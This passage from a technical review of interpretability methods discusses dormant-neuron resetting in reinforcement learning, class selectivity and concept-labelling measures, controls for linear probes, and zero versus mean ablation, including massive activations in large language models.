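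The recycled neurons then become useful through training. Sokar and colleagues tested DQN on 17 Atari games with different replay ratios, meaning the number of weight updates per step of play. At high ratios, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, while the agent with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also did better than weight decay and periodic resets of the network's second-to-last layer. Doubling or quadrupling layer width helped the ordinary agent only slightly and left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same.

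These results are stronger evidence for the value of active neurons than the image-classification experiment, because ReDo acts on the silent neurons themselves. But ReDo gives the network neurons that can learn, and being active is only part of what lets them learn. The gain also doesn't show whether the neurons that were already active were useful.

Sokar and colleagues also tried recycling the neurons with the highest scores and, in a separate test, random neurons. Performance collapsed in both tests. The agents clearly depended on some of these neurons, but because recycling random ones also caused a collapse, the result is little evidence that the most active neurons were the most useful. Recycling a neuron with a constant output can also do damage, because the next layer's biases were learned with that output present.

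### Gradients as a measure of the ability to learn

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that the size of a neuron's output is a poor guide to its ability to learn in newer networks. They give three reasons:

- Residual networks send information along several branches and then combine them. An activation measured after that point does not show what the neurons in each branch contributed.
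- With activation functions such as Leaky ReLU, a neuron can still learn when its weighted sum is negative. A small output does not mean that learning has stopped.
- Normalisation layers rescale outputs across a whole layer, so the size of an output no longer reflects the individual neuron alone.

Their alternative, GraMa, keeps the form of the dormancy score but replaces activations with gradients:

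G_i = E‖∇L_i‖ / ((1/H) Σ E‖∇L_k‖)

Here L is the training loss and ∇L_i is its gradient at neuron i, which measures how much the loss would change if the neuron's value changed slightly. A neuron counts as inactive if G_i is at or below a threshold. ReGraMa resets these neurons the same way ReDo does.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a plain ReLU network, a neuron with a dormancy score of zero also has a GraMa score of zero. The result holds for the gradient that reaches the neuron's incoming weights, because the proof multiplies the gradient at the neuron's output by the slope of ReLU, which is zero for an inactive neuron. Their formula, however, uses the gradient at the output without this multiplication, and that gradient need not be zero for a dead neuron because it depends on the outgoing weights.

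An active neuron can still have a gradient of zero. If its outgoing weights are all zero, changing its output does not affect the loss. A neuron that ReDo has just recycled is in this position until its outgoing weights change.

Liu and colleagues compared ReDo, which selects neurons by activation, with a gradient-based measure in BRO-net, a network with residual branches and normalisation, on a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. ReDo missed neurons with small gradients and reset many that had large gradients but small activations. Pruning the neurons selected by the gradient-based measure harmed performance less than pruning those selected by ReDo. This suggests that some neurons with small activations contributed to performance.

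ReGraMa also earned higher rewards than ReDo on four tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. When Liu and colleagues doubled the size of BRO-net, ReDo made performance worse, while ReGraMa still improved it. In a simpler agent, ReDo worked well with ReLU activations but sometimes did worse than no resetting with sigmoid or tanh. The two methods gave similar improvements in a plain ReLU classifier that had to learn new image classes over time. Many of these comparisons used only three or four training runs per method, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the pattern fits Liu and colleagues' reasons for distrusting activation size.

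A large gradient doesn't prove that a neuron represents something useful either. Neuron A in the cat-and-dog table has a constant output, but changing that constant could affect the loss, so its gradient could be large. Conversely, a neuron may have a small gradient because it already works well and needs little adjustment. GraMa measures how strongly training is currently adjusting a neuron, which is the information a resetting method requires, but not how much the finished network relies on what the neuron represents.

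### Agents with the most active neurons

In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) grow an agent's network during training, starting from about a quarter of its final size. They add the connections with the largest gradients, prune dormant neurons and allow those neurons to return later. When the share of active neurons stops changing much, the agent also revisits its early experience more often to avoid forgetting it.

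Here an active neuron is one that is not dormant, so the share of active neurons does not measure average density. In tests of the method's components, choosing connections by gradient instead of at random increased both the share of active neurons and performance. Adding pruning increased both further.

Comparisons with other methods were less consistent. The researchers trained agents to control five simulated robots, with seven training runs per method. Plasticity injection, which adds a large amount of new network capacity at once, kept more neurons active than any other method but performed well only on Hopper, one of the simpler robots. Neuroplastic expansion did best on four of the five robots. On four other tasks, in which the agent learned from images, periodic resets produced higher peaks in the share of active neurons than neuroplastic expansion did, but performed worse.

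These methods differ in many ways besides activity. For example, resetting a layer destroys what the agent has learned there, so the agent may perform badly even if its newly active neurons are valuable. The comparisons show that keeping more neurons active is not enough to produce the best agent, but they do not show that activity is unimportant.

The share of active neurons can also rise before the agent has learned anything. In another experiment, agents trained on four robots in turn, and the share jumped when the robot changed, then soon fell. The researchers suggest that the new inputs temporarily reactivated dormant neurons. If so, part of the activity was only a response to unfamiliar inputs.

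### Separate measurements in a grokking study

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* examines grokking, a delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data, in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. It tests combinations of seven added mechanisms, with 20 runs per combination. For the trained layers, it reports lifetime sparsity (one minus average density), the share of dead neurons, the average strength of correlation between pairs of neurons (a measure of redundancy), and effective rank as a share of its maximum.

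In one task, sparse parity, each input has 40 values of +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first three. The other task is a noisy version of XOR. Its inputs have 40,000 values each and form four clusters, two for each class, and about 5 percent of the training labels are wrong. The table gives results for six of the configurations. The last column shows when the network first reached perfect test accuracy, averaged over the runs that reached it.

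| Task and configuration | Lifetime sparsity | Dead neurons | Mean correlation | Effective rank | Perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, no lateral inhibition or decorrelation | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.129 | 0.007 | Epoch 17 |
| Parity, no gain or threshold modulation | 0.862 | 0.559 | 0.066 | 0.012 | Epoch 17 |
| XOR, all connections, no threshold modulation | 0.836 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.191 | Step 2,503 |
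| XOR, 35% of connections, no gain modulation or decorrelation | 0.840 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.723 | Step 2,353 |
| XOR, 35% of connections, no lateral inhibition or homeostasis | 0.249 | 0.051 | 0.363 | 0.198 | Step 4,122 |
| XOR, all connections, gain modulation only | 0.184 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.446 | Never |

Networks with similar average densities can differ widely in dead-neuron fraction and effective rank. The first four configurations have average densities between 14 and 16 percent, but their dead-neuron fractions range from 0 to 0.833 and their effective ranks from 0.007 to 0.723. Most of the inactivity in the two parity networks comes from neurons that never respond, whereas in the two sparse XOR networks every neuron responds to some inputs but most are inactive on any given input.

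Higher density was not associated with better generalisation here. The last network has an average density of about 82 percent and never reached 90 percent test accuracy. Its neurons are strongly correlated, so much of its activity is redundant. But high density didn't prevent generalisation, since the network in the row above reached perfect test accuracy in at least some runs with a density of about 75 percent. Effective rank didn't predict generalisation any better, because the network that failed had a higher effective rank than several that succeeded.

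These comparisons can't establish that low density causes generalisation. One of the seven mechanisms, homeostasis, adjusts each neuron's threshold to make it active on about 12 percent of inputs, so it lowers density by design and may improve generalisation for other reasons. The study measures these properties in trained networks, so the table doesn't show whether density changed before or after test accuracy improved.

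The parity results help explain the findings about dormant neurons. In the best parity configuration, 83 percent of neurons are dead, and about seven neurons are enough to reproduce the network's decisions on the training data. The parity rule never changes, so the network loses little by leaving the rest unused. A reinforcement-learning agent has to keep adapting to new targets, so having neurons that can no longer learn harms it more. The number of silent neurons may therefore matter more for what a network can still learn than for how well it performs now.

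### Why the inference works in only one direction

A neuron that outputs exactly zero on every input in a dataset contributes nothing on those data, though it may become active on other inputs. An active neuron does not necessarily contribute anything useful, as neuron A showed. But low activity does not show that a neuron is unimportant. A small output can have a large effect through a large outgoing weight, and a neuron that responds to only one input in a thousand may determine the network's answer on that input.

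None of these experiments tests whether more activity means more use, because none raises a layer's activity while holding constant the scale of its outputs, the length of training and the number of neurons able to learn. The sparsity penalty changed the scale of the outputs and came with longer training, and the methods for resetting or growing networks changed how many neurons could learn.

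## How can one test whether active neurons carry discriminating information?

To find out whether an active neuron distinguishes between different kinds of input, researchers have to compare its outputs on them. They can test one neuron at a time or train a classifier on the outputs of many neurons together.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measure a neuron's class selectivity with the formula

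selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean output for the class that activates it most strongly and μ_−max is its mean output for all other classes. For a ReLU neuron, the index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the neuron. In the earlier cat-and-dog table, A and D score 0, B scores 0.73 and C scores 1. The index therefore separates B from the constant neuron A, although both are active on every picture. Rescaling a neuron's weights does not affect the index, because the scale cancels out.

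Adding a constant to a neuron's output changes its index. Suppose a neuron's mean output is 10 for cats and 9 for dogs. Its index is (10 − 9)/(10 + 9), or about 0.053, which looks negligible. But if its output varies by only about 0.1 within each class, a cut-off at 9.5 separates cats from dogs almost perfectly. Lowering the neuron's bias by 8 would change the means to 2 and 1 and raise the index to 0.33. The next layer's biases could compensate, so the network would still compute the same function. This is a particular problem for neurons that are active on nearly every input, because a large average output can make the index badly understate how well they discriminate.

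The index can also overstate discrimination. A neuron that responds only to a single picture of a cat scores 1. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they sampled in AlexNet's dense layer fc7 scored above 0.9. One unit in fc6, another dense layer, scored 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed Monarch butterflies. However, about 17 percent of the images activated this unit to some degree, and only around 1 percent of those were Monarchs. It did not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images.

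### Comparing selectivity measures

The class selectivity index leaves out how much a neuron's output varies within each class. The standardised mean difference, often called d-prime, includes it:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the within-class standard deviations. The table compares the two measures with the mutual information between a neuron's graded output and the class. The neurons are invented, and cats and dogs are equally common. In the first two rows, the outputs follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation shown.

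| Output on cats | Output on dogs | Firing rate | Class selectivity | d | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 0.1 | 9 ± 0.1 | 100% | 0.053 | 10 | About 1 bit |
| 10 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 100% | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.04 bits |
| 5 on one cat in 100, otherwise 0 | Always 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.005 bits |
| Always 1 | 0 or 2, equally often | 75% | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The first two neurons have the same firing rate and the same index, but the first separates the classes and the second barely does. The neuron with the highest index carries almost no information. In the last row, the two means are equal, so both the index and d are 0, yet an output of 1 always means a cat. Mutual information is correct in every row, but it takes more data to estimate because it depends on the whole distribution of outputs.

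With many classes, the index and mutual information can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a neuron outputs exactly 1 for the first class, 2 for the second and so on up to 10. Its index is only 0.33, but its output identifies the class, so it carries 3.32 bits. A neuron that is active on every picture of one class and on nothing else has an index of 1 but carries only 0.469 bits.

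Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is low for units whose information is spread thinly over all the classes. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they found that batch normalisation lowered the class selectivity of the convolutional channels but raised their mutual information with the class.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network that recognises both faces and objects: an index based on the ratio of responses to faces and other images, d-prime, a t-test and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. At the cut-offs they used, the index classified up to 20 percent of a layer's individual units as face-selective, while none of the other measures went above 3 percent. When they combined the units of each convolutional filter, d-prime gave the highest share, up to 35 percent. The share of selective neurons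 in a layer therefore depends on the measure and cut-off, just as activation density depends on the threshold.

From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the measures agreed more in the trained network than in the same network before training, when its weights were random. Agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. Other researchers have found face-selective units in untrained networks too, so a high score on a single measure is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about faces.

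The choice of measure mattered much less for groups of filters. Lado and Dobs used each measure to select the same number of filters, then trained a classifier on each group's activations to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was about the same for all four measures. But they did not include a group of randomly chosen filters, so it's unclear how much selecting for faces helped.

### Concept labels on dense-layer neurons

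A neuron may also respond to something that isn't one of the network's output classes. To test for this, researchers can find a concept that seems to describe what activates the neuron, then check whether new examples of the concept activate it more than other inputs do. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) did this in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* for the final dense layer of a text classifier, which has 64 ReLU neurons. The classifier sorts AG News articles into world, sports, business and science/technology news with 90 percent accuracy.

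Das and colleagues ran the 7,600 test articles through the network and recorded each neuron's highest output. Articles that produced at least 80 percent of this maximum formed the neuron's positive set, and articles at or below 20 percent formed its negative set. They extracted the most distinctive words in the positive set, removed those that were also common in the negative set, and matched the rest to nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. This gave one neuron the label "software, code, internet". They excluded eleven neurons that were never active or whose words did not match any nouns.

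For each of the remaining 53 neurons, GPT-4 wrote 20 target sentences containing the concepts in its label and 20 non-target sentences without them. A neuron counted as active if its output exceeded 80 percent of its maximum. Das and colleagues tested each label on half of the sentences and confirmed it if at least 80 percent of the target sentences activated the neuron. This confirmed 31 labels, and 25 of them passed again on the other half. The "software, code, internet" neuron was active on 90 percent of its target sentences and 20 percent of its non-target sentences.

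These percentages depend on the cut-off, so Das and colleagues added a Mann–Whitney U test, which uses the graded outputs. The test ranks all the sentences by the neuron's output and checks whether target sentences rank higher than expected by chance. The statistic U can be defined as the number of target/non-target pairs in which the non-target sentence has the higher output, so a U of 0 means that every target sentence outranks every non-target sentence. Dividing U by the number of pairs and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that a random target outranks a random non-target (ties count as half). This probability is a better measure of how well the neuron discriminates than the p-value, because even a tiny difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

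In the AG News study, 23 of the 25 neurons had p-values below 0.05. For 20 neurons, the z-score is −3.7796, the value for complete separation of 10 target and 10 non-target sentences. But for 15 of those neurons, at least one target sentence was below the activity cut-off and at least one non-target sentence was above it, so the separation cannot have been complete. The percentages and the test results therefore cannot both be right if they describe the same sentences. The general pattern is probably real, since the target percentages are so much higher, but the p-values are weak evidence for it.

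The labels also overlap heavily. Seven of the 25 neurons have labels about Iraq and Gaza, seven about sports and leisure, and six about software. These labels mostly match the network's four output classes, so the neurons may together carry much less information than 25 neurons with distinct labels would.

The method came from work on images, including *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024). One neuron in that study, labelled "Living Room", was active on 78 percent of target images and 67.5 percent of others, a difference that was not significant. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the approach with several sets of scene photographs in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*. They also analysed a dense layer of 64 neurons, but took the labels from a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories and collected test images from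 Google.

Two neurons in their results are especially relevant here, because both were active on nearly everything:

| Label | Active on targets | Active on non-targets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter and Bulletin board | 100% | 97% | 0.68 |
| Mountain | 100% | 91% | 0.000000003 |

The "Counter and Bulletin board" neuron had a slightly lower average output on its target images than on the others, so its label was wrong or useless. The "Mountain" neuron's average output was more than twice as high on mountain images as on others. If the two kinds of image were equally common, its on/off state would carry only about 0.05 bits about whether an image showed a mountain, but its graded output discriminates well. The two neurons would contribute almost equally to a count of active neurons.

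### Why a common response can still be a poor sign

The share of a neuron's activations that are on target images depends on how common targets are, as well as on the percentages of target and non-target images that activate it. Suppose a neuron is active on 90 percent of target images and 60 percent of others, and 100 out of 1,000 images are targets. It is active on 90 targets and 540 other images, so about 14 percent of its activations are on targets. Since 10 percent of the images are targets anyway, knowing that the neuron is active helps very little in identifying them. In a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, 60 percent of the same neuron's activations would be on targets.

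The share of a neuron's detections that are wrong depends partly on how common the concept is, which Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) overlook in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. Their "buffet" neuron exceeded 20 percent of its maximum output on 12.4 percent of images without a buffet. They infer that, if this figure holds up, at most about 12.4 percent of the neuron's detections are wrong. But if one image in 100 shows a buffet, about 92 percent of the detections would be wrong, even if the neuron detected every buffet.

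The opposite mistake is to dismiss a neuron because its preferred class is rare. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. They report that over 99 percent of the images above the best unit's ideal threshold did not show its preferred class, the Monarch butterfly. But only about one image in 580 was a Monarch, so even a small share of the other images would outnumber the Monarchs.

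The same unit had an informedness of 0.91, meaning that the share of Monarchs above the threshold was 91 percentage points higher than the share of other images above it. This implies that at most about 98 percent of the images above the threshold were false alarms, slightly less than the figure Gale and colleagues report. The unit therefore discriminates very well, although it is a poor butterfly detector on its own.

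Combining neurons can reduce false activations. Dalal and colleagues found three "skyscraper" neurons that were each active on between 52 and 70 percent of non-target images. All three were active together on 29 percent of non-target images and 95 percent of skyscraper images. If their false activations were independent, all three would be active together on only about 20 percent of non-target images, so the neurons partly respond to the same non-target images. Requiring a fourth neuron to be active cut false activations to 13 percent but also reduced correct ones to 81 percent.

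### How a linear probe works

A linear probe extends this idea from a few hand-picked neurons to a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Collect inputs with known labels and divide them into a training set and a test set.
2. Run the inputs through the network without changing its weights, and record the layer's activations on each input as a vector h.
3. Give each class c a score, s_c = w_c·h + b_c, and convert the scores into probabilities, P(c) = e^(s_c) / Σ e^(s_j).
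4. Adjust the weights w_c and biases b_c to make the correct labels in the training set as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.
5. Measure how often the most probable class is correct on the test set.

For the cat-and-dog table, a probe could predict "cat" whenever neuron B's output exceeds 1.5. Neuron A cannot help, because it adds the same amount to a class's score for every picture. The main advantage of a probe over a count of active neurons is that a constant response doesn't improve the probe's accuracy.

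When some classes are more common than others, a probe can get high accuracy just by predicting the most common one. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. With two classes, a probe that always predicts the same one then scores 50 percent.

### Checking that the probe has not just memorised labels

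Training accuracy is almost meaningless for a linear probe on a wide layer, because with 4,096 neurons the probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 images perfectly, including a random one. The probe must therefore be tested on held-out inputs that are independent of the training inputs. If frames from the same video appear in both sets, the probe may succeed by recognising the video.

Many researchers also train a second probe on shuffled labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, a probe picked the correct one of ten emotions 63.6 percent of the time. With shuffled training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) applied the same control to 13 language models on a three-class task. Accuracy was between 69 and 91 percent with real labels and averaged 33 percent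 with shuffled ones.

Training a probe on shuffled labels is a weaker test than it looks. The shuffled labels have no connection to the test labels, so even a very powerful probe should score near chance. A higher score would point to a mistake, such as test data in the training set, or to selective reporting.

Choosing the best of many layers can inflate a probe's score, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows. The paper measures AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The real probes still did better, scoring between 0.71 and 0.77. The right baseline for the best of many layers is therefore the best of many layers under shuffled labels,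 not 0.5.

Shuffling also doesn't show where the information comes from. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a classifier that used only the words in the text, without the language model, reached 54.6 percent accuracy. The layer's activations added only 9 percentage points to that. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also uses a text-only classifier as a control. It compresses the activations to 64 random combinations as well, and warns that accuracy after compression is not a chance baseline, because the combinations still contain some of the original information.

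In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) created a harder control. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's tag, without any information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy "selectivity", which is unrelated to the class selectivity of neurons.

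| Probe | Layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but let it memorise most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to limit what probes learn, did not reliably increase the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random tags. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 neurons increased the gap from 4.5 to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

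The last row is a different kind of control, an untrained layer with random weights. Its inputs are ELMo's word embeddings, which encode each word without its context. A probe on this layer was nearly as accurate as a probe on ELMo's second layer. Random weights preserve much of the information in their input, so high accuracy alone does not show that training made a layer informative. But the smaller gap suggests that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words. An untrained network is an especially useful comparison for dense layers because about half of the neurons in an untrained ReLU layer are active.

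*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 94.3 percent on parts of speech and 74.5 percent on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe, because a representation that identifies each word also makes random tags easier to learn.

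*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is short if the labels are easy to learn from the activations, so the measure reflects how difficult the probe's task was as well as its final accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about whether probes should be simple. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, the amount of information in a representation is different from how easy it is to extract, and a restricted probe may miss information that is present. For example, a linear probe can miss the information in the earlier pair of neurons, whose on/off states agree on every cat and disagree on every dog. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore a reason to try a nonlinear one, though this does not always help. In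 *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe reached an accuracy of only 0.560 on some small sequence models, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.525.

A linear probe is usually the better first test of whether active neurons carry discriminating information. Each neuron in the next dense layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the same activations, so a linear probe tests for information in a form that layer could readily use.

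### Separating information from activity

A probe can pass all these controls even if overall activity explains its success. Suppose bright pictures activate more neurons than dark ones, and most of the cat pictures are bright. The layer's activity would then predict "cat" quite well, even if the layer contained nothing specific to cats. Three further comparisons can help detect such cases using only the activations already recorded.

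The simplest test is to train a probe on only the number of active neurons for each input. In the cat-and-dog table, the counts are 3 and 4 for the cats and 2 and 3 for the dogs, so the best cut-off classifies three of the four pictures correctly. A probe trained on the full activations classifies all four correctly.

Another test is to compare a probe trained on the graded outputs with one trained on the on/off states. If we remove neuron C from the table, Cat 1 and Dog 1 have identical on/off states, and so do Cat 2 and Dog 2. No classifier can separate cats from dogs using those states, but B's graded output still separates them perfectly. We should expect a difference like this in very dense layers, where on/off states carry little information.

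Finally, researchers can compare probes trained on different groups of neurons. The groups need to be the same size, because a probe with more neurons usually does better. To test whether highly active neurons are more informative, researchers could compare the 100 neurons with the highest firing rates with several random groups of 100. To test whether discrimination matters at a given level of activity, they could match each high-d neuron with a low-d neuron that has nearly the same firing rate, and then train a probe on each group. They should choose the neurons using only the training set. Otherwise, the high-d group will include neurons that separated the test inputs by chance.

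| Comparison | If accuracy is similar | If the first is much more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained network | Training did not make the label easier to read from this layer | Training made the label easier to read |
| All activations and active count | Overall activity is enough to predict the label | Which neurons respond, or how strongly, matters |
| Graded outputs and on/off states | The pattern of active neurons is enough | The size of the outputs carries extra information |
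| Most active neurons and random groups | High firing rates do not mark out informative neurons | Responsiveness and information go together in this layer |
| High-d and low-d neurons with equal firing rates | Single-neuron scores do not predict what a group carries | Firing rate misses a real difference in discrimination |

These outcomes apply only to the label tested. The number of active neurons in a layer may predict brightness well but species badly, and neurons that carry no information about either may still distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that highly active neurons are merely responsive, unless researchers have tried labels the network plausibly needs.

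### The most responsive neurons in mouse visual cortex

Neurons can be both responsive and informative, and those in the mouse primary visual cortex may be an example. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) analyses recordings of about 10,000 neurons per mouse, made while the animals viewed 2,800 images. Wang, Gao and colleagues trained two networks together, one on the images and one on the neurons' responses. Each network produces a map of 16 × 64 numbers, and training makes the two maps similar when the response was to that image. Given the neural responses to a new image, the method picked the correct image from 280 candidates 36.8 percent of the time on average, compared with about 0.4 percent for guessing.

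Wang and colleagues then ranked the neurons by response size and rebuilt the neural map using only the highest-ranked ones. On average, the top 12 percent of neurons were enough to reach a similarity of at least 0.9 with the map from all the neurons. Randomly chosen groups had to be substantially larger to reach the same similarity. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small group of highly responsive neurons drives the alignment between neural activity and images.

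However, the model's first step multiplies each neuron's response by learned weights, so a neuron with a response near zero contributes almost nothing directly to the map. Keeping the largest responses would therefore tend to preserve the map even if they were no more informative than the others. The 0.9 also measures similarity to the model's own full map, not how often the smaller group identifies the correct image. A stronger test would put all neurons' responses on the same scale and then compare retrieval accuracy for equal-sized groups.

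If the neurons were ranked separately for each image, the most responsive ones would differ from image to image, and which neurons made the list would itself be informative. The result would then be evidence for selective responses, not for neurons that respond strongly to everything. It also concerns only the most responsive 12 percent of neurons, so it supports the value of strong responses more than that of having many active neurons.

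### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe shows that a layer contains information about a label, but not that the network uses that information. For example, a probe predicted parts of speech from Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer with high accuracy, although no later layer had learned to use that layer's output.

The same problem affects measures of single neurons. Lado and Dobs ranked filters by how much damage their removal caused and compared this ranking with each selectivity measure. The face selectivity index matched it most closely, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29. Yet the filters chosen by all four measures supported similar decoding accuracy, so finding out which information a network relies on requires ablation.

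## What happens when neurons are removed by how often or how strongly they fire?

Ablation tests whether a network relies on particular neurons. It usually has five steps:

1. Choose the neurons. Researchers can choose them by firing rate, output size or selectivity, and can also ablate directions that combine many neurons.
2. Choose a value to replace each neuron's output.
3. Run the network on test inputs with the replacement in place, and let the later layers compute as usual.
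4. Compare the loss or accuracy with that of the unmodified network.
5. Repeat with random groups of the same size, because removing enough neurons of any kind eventually does damage.

The value chosen in step 2 can decide the result, especially for neurons that are active most of the time.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero ablation sets a neuron's output to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average output over a dataset. Resampling replaces it with the neuron's output on another, randomly chosen input.

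Suppose a neuron outputs 10.5 for every cat and 9.5 for every dog. A neuron in the next layer multiplies this output by 4, subtracts 40, and adds the contributions of other neurons, which come to 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. The network outputs "cat" if the total is positive.

| Replacement | Total for cats | Total for dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −5 | 100% |
| Zero | −37 | −43 | 50% |
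| Mean (10) | 3 | −3 | 100% |
| Resampled | 1 or 5 | −5 or −1 | 100% |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look essential because it removes the output of about 10 that offsets the bias of −40. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes only the difference between the neuron's outputs for cats and dogs, and the other neurons can still classify every picture. Classification therefore depends on the neuron's average output, but not on the information it carries about cats and dogs. A neuron that always output exactly 10 would still be needed to offset the bias, even though it would carry no information about the picture.

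The effect is easy to calculate for a neuron with mean output μ, standard deviation σ and a weight w to a neuron in the next layer. The average squared change in the receiving neuron's sum is

zero: w²(μ² + σ²)

mean: w²σ²

resampled: 2w²σ²

In the example, these come to 1,604, 4 and 8. Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it removes the variation due to the current input and adds variation from a different input.

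The μ² term matters most for highly active neurons. If a neuron outputs either 0 or one fixed value, μ² as a share of μ² + σ² equals its firing rate. Removing the average output then accounts for 99 percent of the squared change under zero ablation at a firing rate of 0.99, but 1 percent at a firing rate of 0.01. Zero ablation can therefore make highly active neurons seem important even if their outputs barely distinguish between inputs.

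Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never produces, and later layers may react to that value in unusual ways. For example, a neuron that outputs only 0 and 10, equally often, has a mean of 5. Resampling avoids this by using only values the neuron does produce. When researchers resample a group of neurons, they can take all the values from the same input, which preserves the combinations of values within the group.

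### Massive activations in language models

Some language models depend on a few very large values that carry very little information. Each token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state, and each layer adds its output to this vector. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a number in the hidden state a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short text, the hidden states at one layer of LLaMA2-7B contain about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. These appear in two fixed positions of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

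The largest massive activation averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appeared, then measured accuracy on five tests and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
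|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like biases. They also trained models with extra learnable bias vectors in the attention layers. These models did not develop massive activations, which supports this explanation.

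Replacing the massive activations with their mean left them at their usual tokens, though, so it tested whether their size carries information, not whether their location does. Their location depends on the text, since one of them occurs at the first full stop. They are also values in the hidden state, not neurons in a dense layer, and they are very strong on a few tokens instead of active on most. They are still fairly closely connected to dense layers, because *House of Cards* (2024), which mainly examines Llama-3-8B, traces them to the intermediate state of a feed-forward module.

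*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment on many more models. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for six of them.

| Model | Unmodified | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
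| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

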